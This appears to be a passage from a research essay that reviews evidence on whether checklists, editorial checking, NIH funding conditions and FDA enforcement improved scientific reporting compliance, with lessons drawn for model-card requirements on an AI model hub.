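Hair and colleagues describe the form as having "little or no impact", but their detailed results suggest a small impact rather than none. Authors in the checklist group reported 29 of the 38 subitems more often than authors in the usual group, six less often, and three equally often. Excluding husbandry, the average increase was about two percentage points. The subitems come from the same papers, so they aren't 38 independent tests, but the pattern fits the increase in the median.

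The figures for randomisation suggest that the form may have had more effect than the main results show. The checklist combines randomisation and blinding in one subitem, on which the two groups were almost the same, at 8.3% and 10.5%. When Hair and colleagues analysed the two practices separately, they found the 12-point difference for randomisation shown in the table. If the form had no effect, a gap that large would occur by chance in only about one in 800 trials. But they had not planned to look at randomisation separately, and it was one of several items they examined this way, so the result is suggestive at best.

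Hair and colleagues did not think an improvement of this size was worth having. They had designed the trial to detect a rise from 30% to 50% on a subitem, and they argued that anything much smaller would not justify the extra work for authors. That seems right for a journal where each form takes a researcher's time and delays the paper for days. On a model hub, where a form could take a minute and delay nothing, a gain of two points might be worth the effort, though it would hardly solve the problem.

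### Why the form did so little

One explanation is that the trial's main outcome was too strict. It was the share of papers that reported all 38 subitems, so a paper could improve a lot and still not count as a success. The journal's editors had guessed beforehand that almost no papers would meet this standard.

That explains the zeros but not the other results. The median paper gained one subitem, and the median doesn't depend on full compliance. Compliance would also have been low under a much shorter standard. Only five papers in the usual group and three in the checklist group reported all four of randomisation, blinding, exclusions and sample size, the items that matter most for judging whether an experiment is biased.

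The scoring limited how much improvement the trial could detect. Seven subitems were so rare, or assessors judged them so strictly, that fewer than 5% of papers in either group met them. More than 85% of papers in both groups met another five. The remaining 26 subitems had plenty of room to improve, but only husbandry improved much.

The checklist may also have been too long. Someone given 38 items may complete the easy ones and then lose patience. Hair and colleagues suggest starting with fewer items, much as the 2020 revision of ARRIVE did with its Essential 10.

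A shorter list may not be enough. More than half of the 2021 papers that Lin and colleagues scored left out 11 of the 38 subitems, including seven from the Essential 10. Those papers came out only a year after the revision, so authors may not have caught up with it. The *PLOS ONE* trial doesn't show whether a shorter list would be enough, because everyone in the checklist group got the same long form.

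Timing probably mattered more. The email arrived after the experiment was over and the paper was written, so a laboratory that had not randomised its animals could no longer do so. It could still have satisfied the item by saying that it had not randomised them, but few authors want to draw attention to a weakness just before the referees read the paper. Other laboratories may have been unable to report details they had never recorded, such as why three mice were missing from the analysis.

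This would also explain why husbandry improved so much more than the other items. A laboratory usually knows its lighting schedule and what it feeds its animals, and can add a sentence about them without redoing any work or admitting a shortcoming. But the subitem on how researchers chose the number of animals often requires a calculation they never made. Hair and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it doesn't fit every item. Housing should be just as easy to describe, yet fewer than 3% of papers in the checklist group met that subitem, perhaps because it requires several details.

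For fine-tuned models, the closest equivalents to husbandry are the base model and the training method, which the developer knows and has no reason to hide. The effect on safety behaviour is more like the sample size calculation. If the developer of VetChat first sees a question about it on the upload page, the honest answer is "not tested", and it is tempting to leave the box empty or write something reassuring. If developers knew about the rule before they started training, they could at least run a test and keep a record of their data.

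Hair and colleagues' main explanation is that nobody checked whether papers followed the checklist. Authors could return the form without changing the paper, and those who ignored it got only a second email. Hair and colleagues contrast this with the Nature journals, where a compulsory checklist came with much closer editorial involvement and better reporting. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research improve reporting?* (2019) studies that change.

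The trial is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because it had no third group of papers whose forms somebody checked. It does show that a form nobody checked did not work at a large journal, even when authors believed that their papers could not advance without it. The email had told them so, and they had no way of knowing that this was untrue.

Authors used the ARRIVE form to state where in the paper the information was. The form was a separate document, so filling it in added nothing to what readers saw. A model hub's form would more likely collect the information itself and display it on the model's page, so a developer who typed in the name of a dataset would already have documented it. An unchecked form might therefore improve the completeness of model cards more than it improved that of papers, but the answers might not be true. Even in medicine, authors' forms and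 their papers may disagree, which is the subject of *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported* (2018).

### Assessors often disagree

Anyone enforcing a checklist has to decide whether a document meets it. In the *PLOS ONE* trial, two people scored every paper without seeing each other's answers, so their scores can be compared to see how often they agreed.

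The two assessors agreed fairly well overall, giving the same answer to at least 80% of the questions for 72% of the papers. But agreement varied widely from question to question. Hair and colleagues measured it with kappa, a statistic that is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Kappa was 0.90 for whether the title named the species. It was –0.03, about what guessing would produce, for whether the paper explicitly stated the unit of analysis for at least one test, such as whether each animal or each cage counted as one observation.

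To qualify, volunteers had to score three practice papers in a row with at least 80% of their answers correct overall and no mistakes on the most important items. Of the 360 people who registered, 47 completed the training and 42 of those scored a paper. Hair and colleagues put part of the blame on the checklist, because it was often unclear how many of the details listed under an item an author had to give.

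In other reviews, assessors agreed reasonably well overall. Srinivasan and colleagues found a kappa of 0.64 when two people judged the same ten trial reports. Before starting their review, Lin and colleagues had three assessors score the same 14 papers. Agreement was 0.83 for the original checklist and 0.75 for the revised one, on a different scale that also has a maximum of 1. Averages like these can hide individual items on which assessors disagree, as the *PLOS ONE* results show.

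Disagreement does limited harm in a study, because a third person can settle it and the errors affect both groups alike. It does more harm under a rule with consequences, because a developer whose model is refused over an incomplete card will want to know why a similar card got through. A hub could defend rejecting a card that doesn't name a base model, since anyone can check that, but it would find it much harder to defend rejecting one that doesn't describe the model's limits "adequately". For VetChat, some reviewers would accept a sentence saying the model may give wrong answers, and others would want to know about the doses.

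So the items a hub could enforce most consistently may not be the ones users most need. The hub could narrow this gap by splitting a vague item into several factual questions. For example, it could ask whether the developer tested the model's refusals after fine-tuning, which test they used, and what the result was, rather than whether the card discusses safety. Two reviewers would usually agree on whether a card answers those questions. But splitting items makes the form longer, and authors already left much of the ARRIVE checklist unanswered.

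Automated checking avoids disagreement between reviewers but introduces other errors. In Srinivasan and colleagues' study, people reviewed a sample of the language model's decisions and rated 81% as correct, 10% as partly correct and 8% as wrong. The model did badly on items about events that don't happen in every trial, such as a change to the methods after the trial had begun. If a report didn't mention a change, the model often marked the item as missing, although there may have been nothing to report. Srinivasan and colleagues had to drop four such items from their analysis. A person often couldn't have told whether there had been a change either, because the report didn't state that there were none.

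## What changes when editors or reviewers check?

At *PLOS ONE*, authors returned the ARRIVE form, but nobody compared it with the paper, and the papers barely improved. Other journals have had someone check papers against a list of items and ask the authors for whatever was missing. Reporting usually improved, sometimes by a lot, but not when journals just asked their ordinary peer reviewers to check.

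### The Nature journals' checklist

In May 2013, *Nature* and its sister journals in the life sciences began requiring authors to complete a checklist while revising their papers. Authors had to say whether they had taken certain precautions against bias and where in the paper they described them. Four of the items came from a 2012 consensus statement on what readers most need to know about an animal experiment: randomisation, blinding, sample size and exclusions.

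In *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research*, the NPQIP Collaborative group, led from the University of Edinburgh, matched 448 papers from the Nature journals, 223 from before the change and 225 from after it, each with a paper on a similar topic that another publisher released at around the same time. A researcher blacked out the authors' names and the dates, and two trained assessors scored each paper. Authors got credit for randomisation, blinding or sample size if they stated whether they had taken the precaution, so saying they had not taken it also counted.

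These are the shares of papers on live animals that covered each item:

| Item | Nature journals, before | Nature journals, after | Other journals, before | Other journals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 10% | 68% | 6% | 12% |
| Blinding | 6% | 63% | 2% | 5% |
| Sample size | 4% | 64% | 1% | 3% |
| Exclusions | 14% | 31% | 10% | 12% |
| All four | 0% | 16% | 1% | 1% |

Reporting of three of the items rose by almost 60 points, far more than any increase found in the research on endorsement. Reporting of exclusions rose by only 17 points, perhaps because authors who had kept every animal in the analysis thought they had nothing to report.

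The 16% for all four items was well short of the group's original target of 80%. Before looking at any data, the group switched to measuring the size of the increase instead. The 80% target was demanding because, if the four items were independent, authors would have had to report each one in about 95% of papers. In an earlier review of 1,073 papers from leading British institutions, only one met the standard.

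Much of the improvement came from authors admitting that they had not done something. Of the 117 later papers that met the sample size item, 90 contained no calculation and typically met it with a statement that none had been done. The share of papers with a reported sample size calculation also rose, but only from 2% to 15%. The share whose authors reported blinding rose from 4% to 23%. The group considers an admission much more useful to readers than silence, which seems right. The results also suggest that people will say "not tested" about their own work if someone presses them for an answer.

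The same checklist improved reporting much less for experiments on cells. The share of those papers covering all four items rose from zero to 3%, and only 23% mentioned blinding after the change. Blinding and randomisation are less common in that kind of work, so authors and editors may have thought the questions didn't apply.

The NPQIP group never saw the completed forms, so it is unclear how strictly the editors enforced the checklist. When a published paper lacked an item, the editor may have accepted a form with that part left blank, or the author and editor may both have thought the paper covered the item when the assessors did not. The group says the journals worked with authors to get the form completed, and it thinks staff and referees probably paid more attention to reporting in general after the change. The results therefore reflect the combined effect of the form and the editors'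 work.

### *Nature* against *Cell*

The NPQIP group's comparison papers came from 198 different journals, most of them less selective than *Nature*. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* (Han, Olonisakin and colleagues, 2017) used a closer match, comparing *Nature* with *Cell*, which is about as prestigious and covers similar subjects. *Cell* recommended that authors report much the same information but had no form for them to complete.

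Editors told the team that *Nature* would not send a paper to referees until it had the checklist, and that authors had to submit a new one with every revision. The NPQIP group describes a less strict procedure, in which the form came only at the revision stage.

Han and colleagues scored papers on mammals from early 2013 and early 2015, taking 20 from *Nature* and 20 from *Cell* in each period. The share of papers that stated whether the researchers had randomised rose from 15% to 85% at *Nature* and fell from 5% to zero at *Cell*. The share that reported on blinding rose from 35% to 100% at *Nature* and from 5% to 30% at *Cell*. For sample size, the share rose from 5% to 75% at *Nature* and was zero at *Cell* in both years. About half of the *Nature* papers that met an item did so by reporting that the researchers had not taken the precaution.

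With 20 papers in each group, a single paper moves the result by five points, so the perfect score for blinding probably overstates the true rate. The assessors also gave a paper credit for details that appeared only in an earlier article it cited. But the gap between the journals is much too large to be due to chance, and it is hard to attribute to a general change in attitudes, because *Cell* would have changed too. Reporting of the animals' sex did improve across the two journals together, from 48% to 78%, but Han and colleagues did not attribute that to the checklist.

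### Five medical journals and their abstracts

Neither study can separate the effect of the form from the effect of the editors. A study of abstracts comes closer, because some of the journals acted on a guideline that others only mentioned. Many doctors read only the abstract of a trial, so in January 2008 the CONSORT group published a short version of its checklist for abstracts. *Effect of editors’ implementation of CONSORT guidelines on the reporting of abstracts* (Hopewell, Ravaud and colleagues, 2012) examined what five leading medical journals did with it.

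The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* did not mention the guideline to their authors. The *BMJ* only added it to its instructions. *The Lancet* and the *Annals of Internal Medicine* added it to their instructions and also applied it. They asked authors by email at the revision stage to rewrite the abstract to follow it, or an assistant editor made changes towards the end of the process.

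The researchers scored 955 abstracts published from 2006 to 2009 on nine items that most abstracts had lacked at the start, such as who was blinded, how many patients were in each group, and who paid for the trial. They averaged the scores for each month and used a design called an interrupted time series, because reporting could already have been improving. They fit a line through the months before the change and checked whether later scores departed from it.

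At the two journals that applied the guideline, the average rose slowly from 1.5 items in January 2006 to 2.6 just before the change, then jumped by 1.5 items. By December 2009 it was 5.4, compared with about 3.5 if the earlier trend had continued. The other three journals showed no significant change, including the *BMJ*, where the instructions to authors included the guideline.

The relative gain was larger on the five items that authors most often left out. Abstracts in *The Lancet* and the *Annals* covered an average of 0.4 of these items before the change and 2.9 by the end of 2009.

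Only two journals applied the guideline, so the experiment was small. The people scoring the abstracts could also tell from the house style which journal each came from. *The Lancet* had published the guideline, so its editors may have been unusually keen on it. Still, all five journals were rich and selective, and only the two that applied the guideline improved.

However, abstracts are easy to fix, because an assistant editor can often find the missing details in the full paper. A model card usually doesn't summarize a longer document. If VetChat's developer doesn't describe the forum posts, nobody at Hugging Face can add the description.

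### An extra reviewer in Barcelona

*Medicina Clínica*, a weekly medical journal in Barcelona, has run randomised trials of its own reviewing. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) tested two additions to the journal's usual review by two clinical reviewers. One was a statistician, and the other was a letter suggesting that the clinical reviewers use checklists such as CONSORT. The trial randomly divided 129 papers into four groups, which received the usual review alone, with the statistician, with the letter, or with both.

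Two assessors scored each paper before and after review on a scale from 36 to 180. Adding a statistician to the review raised the improvement by 5.5 points. Suggesting checklists raised it by 0.9 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The journal didn't ask the reviewers whether they used the checklists, and many may have ignored the suggestion.

The next trial combined the two ideas. In *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review*, Cobo, Cortés and colleagues (2011) had a senior statistician check papers against the relevant checklist and write an extra review asking for whatever was missing. Reading a paper took him about 28 minutes, and writing the review took another 41. A typical review contained 13 or 14 suggestions. Of 92 papers that the journal was willing to publish after revision, the researchers assigned 51 to get the extra review and 41 to go without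 it.

Overall quality improved in 43% of the papers in the extra-review group and 20% of the others. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average gain was a quarter of a point larger with the extra review, but the plausible range for that difference ran from slightly below zero to about half a point. The trial may have understated the effect a little, because four papers in the comparison group got the extra review by mistake. When the researchers grouped papers by the reviews they actually received, the difference was a third of a point and statistically significant.

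Authors were also less willing to act on the checklist requests than on the ordinary reviewers' comments. Cobo and colleagues think this is because high methodological standards are hard to meet once the research is finished. The *PLOS ONE* form also came after the research was finished. Authors asked to "specify the reasons" for a sample size may also not realize that they can answer that there were none.

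*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) combines the two Barcelona trials and concludes that checklists had no effect on the final papers. The average effect was positive, but the range of plausible values was wide and included zero. The analysis used papers from the first trial whose reviewers had only received a letter, and papers from the second that a statistician had checked item by item. There is no reason to expect such different interventions to have the same effect, and averaging them hides any difference.

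### Eight items and a PhD student

The randomised trial with the clearest success was also the smallest. *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial at *BMJ Open*, a large general medical journal that already required a completed CONSORT checklist with each trial report. The team randomly assigned 24 papers, half to the usual peer review and half to the usual review plus a check.

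David Blanco, then a PhD student who had spent two years studying how to get authors to follow checklists, did all the checking himself. He checked only eight CONSORT items, chosen because readers need them to judge whether a trial is biased and because authors often report them badly. He used the author's own checklist to find where each item was supposed to be reported. Then he wrote precise requests, each with an example of good reporting. If the authors had written only that their trial was "double-blind", he asked them to specify who was blinded. The editor sent his requests in the same letter as the referees' comments.

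All 24 papers came with a completed checklist, yet before review they adequately reported fewer than five of the eight items on average. After revision, the checked papers averaged 7.0 items and the others 5.7. After adjusting for differences at the start, the check added 1.4 items, with a plausible range from 0.3 to 2.6. Of the nine checked papers that authors revised, six adequately reported all eight items. Only one of the nine unchecked papers did, and it had already done so before review.

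The journal rejected the other six papers after review, three from each group, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have turned out. They gave higher estimates to papers that had started out worse, reasoning that rejecting a badly reported paper counts as an editorial success. This method is odd, but leaving the six papers out raises the effect to 1.75 items. The effect disappears only if the three rejected papers in the usual group would have become perfect and the three in the checked group would not have improved, which is very unlikely.

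A more serious limitation is that the assessors scored the same eight items Blanco had asked about. The trial doesn't show whether the rest of each paper improved, and authors may have fixed only what he listed. This matters less for a documentation rule, provided its items are the ones users need.

The check took an average of 87 minutes per paper. All authors asked to revise met the journal's deadline, so the extra requests do not seem to have discouraged them.

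### Reminding the reviewers

Having the existing referees do this would be much cheaper. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, tested this in two randomised trials, far larger than the others. When a referee agreed to review a paper in the test group, the journal sent an extra email listing ten important and often neglected items. The email asked the referee to check for them and request any that were missing.

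The first trial covered reports of medical trials at seven journals, including *BMJ Open*, the *BMJ* and *PLOS ONE*. In the 243 that were published, authors adequately reported 69% of the ten items when referees had received the email and 67% when they had not. The second covered trial protocols, the plans that researchers publish before they have results. For the 178 published protocols, the figure was 46% in both groups. The protocols had plenty of room for improvement, so the similar figures aren't just because authors were already reporting well.

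The trials were large enough to rule out a big benefit. The true gain is unlikely to be more than eight percentage points in the first trial or about six in the second.

Speich and colleagues suggest that referees, who are unpaid and already busy, may not want another task. Referees are experts in the paper's subject, but many know no more about reporting checklists than the authors do. Some may not have noticed the email, which arrived separately from the journal's usual instructions. Or referees may have asked for the missing items and the authors ignored them. Blanco and colleagues cite a survey in which some editors worried that referees who had to check reporting would comment less on whether the research was new or important.

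### What the successful checks had in common

| Trial | Who was supposed to check | List | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobo and colleagues (2007) | The usual reviewers, after a letter | Full checklists | No clear effect |
| Cobo and colleagues (2011) | One senior statistician | Full checklists | 43% of papers improved, against 20% |
| Blanco and colleagues | One PhD student | 8 items | 1.4 more items out of 8 |
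| Speich and colleagues | The usual reviewers, after an email | 10 items | No clear effect |

The trials measured different things, so their effect sizes aren't directly comparable. But the second column shows that checking worked when it was one particular person's job. It made little or no difference when a journal added it to the work of people who had other reasons for reading the paper, and nobody would have noticed if they skipped it.

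A short list probably helps, but it isn't enough. Speich's referees had only ten items to look for, and the papers still didn't improve. Blanco had eight and could be exact about each, while the Barcelona statistician worked through whole checklists and got a weaker result. That might be because the checklists were longer, or because most of the Barcelona papers weren't randomised trials and their authors had less practice with this kind of request. No trial has compared a short list with a long one using the same checker.

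All of the successful requests also reached authors before the journal had accepted the paper. Blanco's came in the letter asking for revisions, and *The Lancet* and the *Annals* sent their emails at the same stage. Nobody has tested requests sent after acceptance, but authors would probably have much less reason to reply once their papers had been accepted. Timing alone doesn't explain the results, because *PLOS ONE* also sent its unsuccessful form before acceptance.

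### Would it work at an ordinary journal?

Much of the best evidence comes from journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*, which have paid editors and can reject most submissions. Authors will tolerate many demands to publish there. Hopewell and colleagues acknowledge that what worked at five well-funded journals might not work at smaller ones.

Trial abstracts in psychiatry offer some support for this worry. *Assessing reporting quality of randomized controlled trial abstracts in psychiatry* reports that abstracts earned 38% of the possible points before the CONSORT guideline for abstracts appeared and 45% afterwards. After the guideline, abstracts scored almost the same in journals that endorsed it (46%) as in journals that didn't (45%). Abstracts in the leading general medical journals scored 69%, while those in less-cited psychiatry journals scored about 35% and had not clearly improved.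 So the leading journals have better reporting anyway, and not all of it should be credited to their checks.

However, prestige can't explain why *Nature* improved and *Cell* did not, or why *The Lancet* pulled ahead of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Some evidence also comes from less prestigious journals. *Medicina Clínica* published about a third of the papers it received and had a modest citation record. Blanco and colleagues also cite a 2014 study of a specialist dental journal whose trial reports improved "remarkably" once editors helped check them. By contrast, abstracts in leading dental journals did not improve, so the researchers who scored them called for stricter enforcement.

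Checking can work at a journal that isn't famous, and the checker doesn't have to be a senior editor, but somebody has to have the time. Even at the least prestigious of these journals, authors had a reason to respond because they were waiting to be published. The developer of VetChat, whose model is already online, would lose nothing by ignoring a checker's questions.

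## What have funders and regulators achieved by attaching consequences?

Journal editors can hold back a paper until its authors supply what is missing, funders can withhold money, and regulators can impose fines. Medical researchers have faced this kind of pressure to put their papers in a free archive, enter their trials in a public registry, and post the results there. These cases are useful because the duty stayed much the same while the consequence changed or went unused.

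Compliance rose quickly when researchers needed it to get published, and probably also when they needed it to get paid. It was much weaker under a US law that allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, and the regulator does not seem to have fined anyone under that law.

### Putting papers in a free archive

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest public funder of medical research. In 2005 it began asking researchers to deposit NIH-funded papers in PubMed Central, a free online archive. It made this compulsory in April 2008, and in late 2012 it announced that it would delay grant payments to researchers who had not complied.

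*Open Access Mandates* (Poynder, 2012) includes an exchange with the NIH that gives the compliance rates up to 2012. The rates are harder to interpret because the NIH was also changing other things in those years.

| When | What the NIH did | What else changed | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2005 | Asked for papers | New online submission system | 19% |
| From April 2008 | Required them | Easier submission, and grant applications had to cite the deposit | 49% by the end of 2008, 70% by the end of 2009, 75% in 2012 |
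| From 2013 | Delayed payments | Electronic links between papers and progress reports | More than 10,000 manuscripts in May 2013 alone |

Albanese's *Is the NIH Mandate Working?* gives a voluntary rate of only 4%, possibly because the figure comes from an earlier date. Either way, compliance was still low after three years of voluntary deposit, and it rose by at least 30 percentage points in the nine months after the NIH made deposit compulsory. A general trend towards open publishing would not produce such a sudden jump.

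Easier submission might explain some of it. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2009), the NIH changed its submission system in June 2008 so that the scientist in charge of a grant could leave submission entirely to the paper's authors. Publishers that deposited papers for their authors also got more control over how long each paper stayed private.

Publishers may have deposited most of the manuscripts, although the policy did not apply to them. In a comment on Poynder's article, a director at the publisher Elsevier estimated that more than 60% of the deposited manuscripts came from journals whose publishers deposit them for authors. Elsevier had an interest in showing that publishers were helpful, but the NIH also told Poynder that some publishers deposited papers as a service to authors.

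Universities helped too. *NIH Public Access Compliance* describes a service that Becker Library, the medical library at Washington University in St. Louis, has run with the university's research office since 2006. The library checks which papers by the university's researchers comply and submits manuscripts on the researchers' behalf.

The NIH achieved 75% compliance partly with help from organisations that could deposit papers in bulk. The requirement may still have had an effect, because authors who need a deposit to keep their funding are more likely to want a publisher or librarian to make one. Companies that make fine-tuning software could do the same for model cards, at least for information the software already has.

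### A mandate without much behind it

The Wellcome Trust, a large British medical charity, had a similar mandate from 2006, two years before the NIH. In March 2012 compliance was still only 55%, which the Trust's head of digital services called "simply not acceptable".

Poynder suggests several reasons why the NIH did better. It is a much bigger funder, and it worked harder at getting researchers to comply. It also let publishers keep papers private for up to 12 months, while Wellcome allowed six, so publishers may have been more willing to deposit papers from NIH research.

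Cameron Neylon, a supporter of open access, gave a simpler explanation in a comment below the article. He said NIH researchers could not include a paper in a grant report unless it was in the archive. He had not seen this work in practice, but guidance reproduced by the Association of Research Libraries (ARL) largely confirms his account. From 25 May 2008, applications and progress reports had to give the archive's reference number for every paper covered by the policy, or a temporary number if the final one was not ready.

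Researchers applying for NIH grants wanted to list their good papers, and each paper now needed a number that came only with a deposit. A missing number was visible in the application, which researchers were already writing to get funding, so the NIH did not have to search for violations.

The NIH also had stronger powers, such as temporarily barring researchers from future grants, but their effect is unknown. When Poynder asked how many researchers it had penalised, the NIH replied that its institutes sent letters to those who had not complied and that it kept no statistics.

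### Delayed payments

Compliance with NIH's public access policy had levelled off at about three quarters by 2012. NIH warned in *Upcoming Changes to Public Access Policy Reporting Requirements* that, from spring 2013 at the earliest, it would delay "non-competing continuation" awards if any paper from the grant was missing from the archive. These awards are the yearly instalments of a grant the researcher has already won. A laboratory that pays salaries from the grant would quickly notice a delay.

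In May 2013, authors approved more than 10,000 manuscripts for the archive. *NIH Sees Surge in Open-Access Manuscripts* (Price, 2013) cites a report from *Nature*'s news blog that called this a huge jump from the average.

The surge is consistent with the threat having worked, but it does not show how much compliance rose. Any missing paper from a grant could delay the next instalment, so many researchers were probably depositing papers from earlier years. Clearing such a backlog can sharply raise deposits for a month without changing whether researchers deposit their new papers.

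The NIH was also getting better at finding missing papers. NC State's *NIH Public Access Policy*, a guide for the university's researchers, explains that from 1 July 2013 they had to link each paper electronically to their progress report. That requirement began after the May surge, so it can't fully explain it, although some researchers may have been preparing for the change. After July, nobody could separate the effect of delayed payments from that of better tracking, and delaying payments could hardly have worked without some form of tracking.

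### Registering trials

A trial registry lists trials whether or not anyone publishes them. If a company runs ten trials of a drug and publishes the two with good results, a doctor who checks the registry can see that there were eight others. The United States opened its registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but many researchers did not use it.

In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a group of editors from leading journals, announced that its members would consider a trial for publication only if it was registered. The deadline was 13 September 2005. Deborah Zarin and colleagues, who worked on the registry at the NIH, counted 13,153 registered trials on 20 May 2005 and 22,714 on 11 October, an increase of 73%, according to HealthDay's *Policy Boosts Clinical Trial Registration in 2005*.

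That is about 66 new trials a day, roughly nine times the average since the registry opened. There was no comparison group, but little else could have caused such a large jump around the deadline. Drug safety was in the news at the time, which might have led companies to register more trials. However, Ganguli notes in *A Question of Quality* that the sharpest increase before the deadline was among universities, whose researchers depend most on publication.

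As with the NIH archive, many of the new entries probably covered work already under way, so registrations would not have continued at that rate. But the rule clearly got a lot of trials into the registry, even though the editors had no legal powers.

### Vague entries

Researchers can fill in every field of a registry entry without revealing anything. For example, a company can enter only "new drug" where the form asks for the drug's name. PubMed Central did not have this problem, because a paper is either in the archive or it isn't.

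The editors had noticed this before the deadline. The ICMJE (2005), citing a search that Zarin had run on 4 May, wrote that many entries on ClinicalTrials.gov gave no meaningful information in some important fields. The editors announced that they would treat a field with "uninformative terminology" like a missing one, and that each editor would read the entry when deciding whether to consider the trial.

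Zarin and colleagues checked whether trial records gave specific information in the fields for the treatment's name and the main outcome, and found that the records were generally more complete in October than in May. Records for trials of new drugs still lacked detail, according to HealthDay (2005).

It is hard to tell whether the editors' warning caused the improvement. Universities registered many of the new trials, and they usually have less reason than a drug company to hide what they are testing. Entries could have become more informative on average even if no company changed its habits. Zarin's group could have checked this by following the vague entries from May, but the news reports of their study don't mention such a comparison.

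The same thing could happen on a model hub. If Hugging Face refused uploads with an empty training-data field, many developers would fill it in, but some would write "custom dataset". VetChat's developer could write "pet care questions and answers", which is true but doesn't reveal that most of the answers came from other pet owners. An automated check would accept both entries unless someone had programmed it to reject those phrases.

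### A law with large fines

Since 2007, US law has required the people responsible for most drug and medical device trials, but not early-stage trials, to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the main data. For a decade, it was often unclear which trials the law covered. A more detailed rule took effect in January 2017, and the first results under it were due a year later.

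DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined every trial that was due by 16 September 2019 and that they could identify from public data. There were 4,209:

- 1,722 (41%) had posted results on time.
- 964 (23%) had posted them late.
- 1,523 (36%) had not posted any.

The share of trials that reported on time stopped rising in July 2018, six months after the first deadline. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest share, at 31%.

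The law allows the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to fine those responsible more than $10,000 a day. At the 2019 rate, a sponsor could owe over $4 million for a single trial after a year of daily fines. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in more than $4 billion by September 2019. They found no fines and no public record of enforcement under the new rule.

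The duty had some effect even without fines. Many sponsors posted their results shortly before the one-year deadline, which they would have had no reason to do if they were ignoring the law. Earlier studies had also found much lower reporting rates, including one from 2015 in which only 13% of trials had reported within a year. But those studies included trials that the law did not cover, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

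DeVito and colleagues blame the poor compliance mainly on the lack of enforcement. The FDA had never enforced the law strictly, so there was no period of strict enforcement to compare against, and the timing can't prove their explanation. Posting results also takes far more work than depositing a paper, because someone has to enter the data in tables that must then pass a quality review. Some sponsors might have found this hard even under threat of a fine.

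### What happened when the FDA sent letters

Better evidence on enforcement comes from the few sponsors that the FDA did contact. The FDA first sends a "pre-notice", a letter warning that results seem to be missing and that it will check again after 30 days. If nothing changes, it can send a formal notice of noncompliance, and it can then fine a sponsor that doesn't fix the problem within another 30 days.

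For *Strengthening the FDA’s Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements*, Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021) used a freedom of information request to get every pre-notice the FDA sent from 2013 to April 2021. There were only 58, and 57 concerned missing results. By August 2021, more than 90% of the 57 recipients had posted the missing results, and those who did took a median of about three weeks. The FDA had also sent three formal notices by then, and all three recipients posted their results within a month.

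Ramachandran and colleagues had no comparison group, but DeVito and colleagues' figures provide a rough one. Of the 2,487 trials in that study that missed the deadline, 39% had reported late by September 2019, almost all without a letter. The comparison is inexact because the trials had different amounts of time to catch up and the FDA chose whom to write to, and may have picked sponsors who were easy to reach. Still, the gap between 39% and the more than 90% among letter recipients is hard to explain by selection alone, and many recipients posted results within weeks of a letter after missing the deadline by months or years.

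The letters may have worked because of the threat of a fine or because they alerted somebody to the missed deadline. In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, Wicks and Clissold (2026), who write for a blog on FDA law, attribute most failures to poor organisation. Employees leave, nobody knows whose job it is to report, or the company no longer exists. A letter to a named person would fix many of these problems even without the threat of a fine.

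Publicity may also matter. According to CU Anschutz's *Q & A*, a guide from the University of Colorado's medical campus, a formal notice stays on the FDA's website permanently, even after the sponsor posts the results. A large drug company might mind that more than a modest fine.

No study has separated these explanations, and the difference matters for a model hub, which could easily send automatic reminders to developers whose cards don't name a base model. If the FDA's letters worked mainly as reminders, the hub's might work too, but developers would probably ignore them if the FDA's worked because recipients feared a fine.

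### Why the FDA does not fine anyone

In 2023 the student-led group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 pre-notices a year and to fine sponsors who ignored its formal notices. The FDA (2024) refused both requests but agreed to publish its pre-notices. In its letter, it also explained why enforcement is slow.

To impose a fine, the FDA has to gather evidence, find witnesses and prove the violation. The sponsor is entitled to a hearing before a judge and can then appeal twice, the second time to a federal court. The staff who handle these cases also do other work on the conduct of trials, which the FDA may reasonably consider more urgent than missing results. By December 2023, the FDA had sent five formal notices, and all five cases had ended without a fine.

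The NIH delayed payments until researchers dealt with missing papers, whereas sponsors under the results law can wait until the FDA acts against them. This difference in who has to act first probably matters more than the size of the penalty. A late instalment costs far less than a fine of millions, but a researcher is much more likely to face one than a sponsor is to be fined.

Ramachandran and colleagues estimated that almost 3,000 trials were missing results in January 2021. Even if all 57 pre-notices had concerned those trials, they would have covered only about one in fifty.

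The NIH was prepared to delay payments over a missing paper, and it could have done the same for missing trial results, which matter at least as much to patients. It can withhold grant money from researchers who don't post their results, but Ramachandran and colleagues report that it had not done so as of 2021.

### More letters in 2026

On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials whose results seemed to be missing or had not completed the registry's quality review. The messages did not start formal proceedings, and the FDA (2026) described them as an extra step before it considered further action. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of hiding unfavourable results, while Wicks and Clissold give a more charitable explanation.

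The FDA also reported that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results. That is lower than the 36% in DeVito and colleagues' study, but *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, points out that the FDA did not give the period it had examined. If most of the trials in the FDA's analysis were several years overdue, the figure may be lower because their sponsors had longer to report. The two studies may also have counted different trials.

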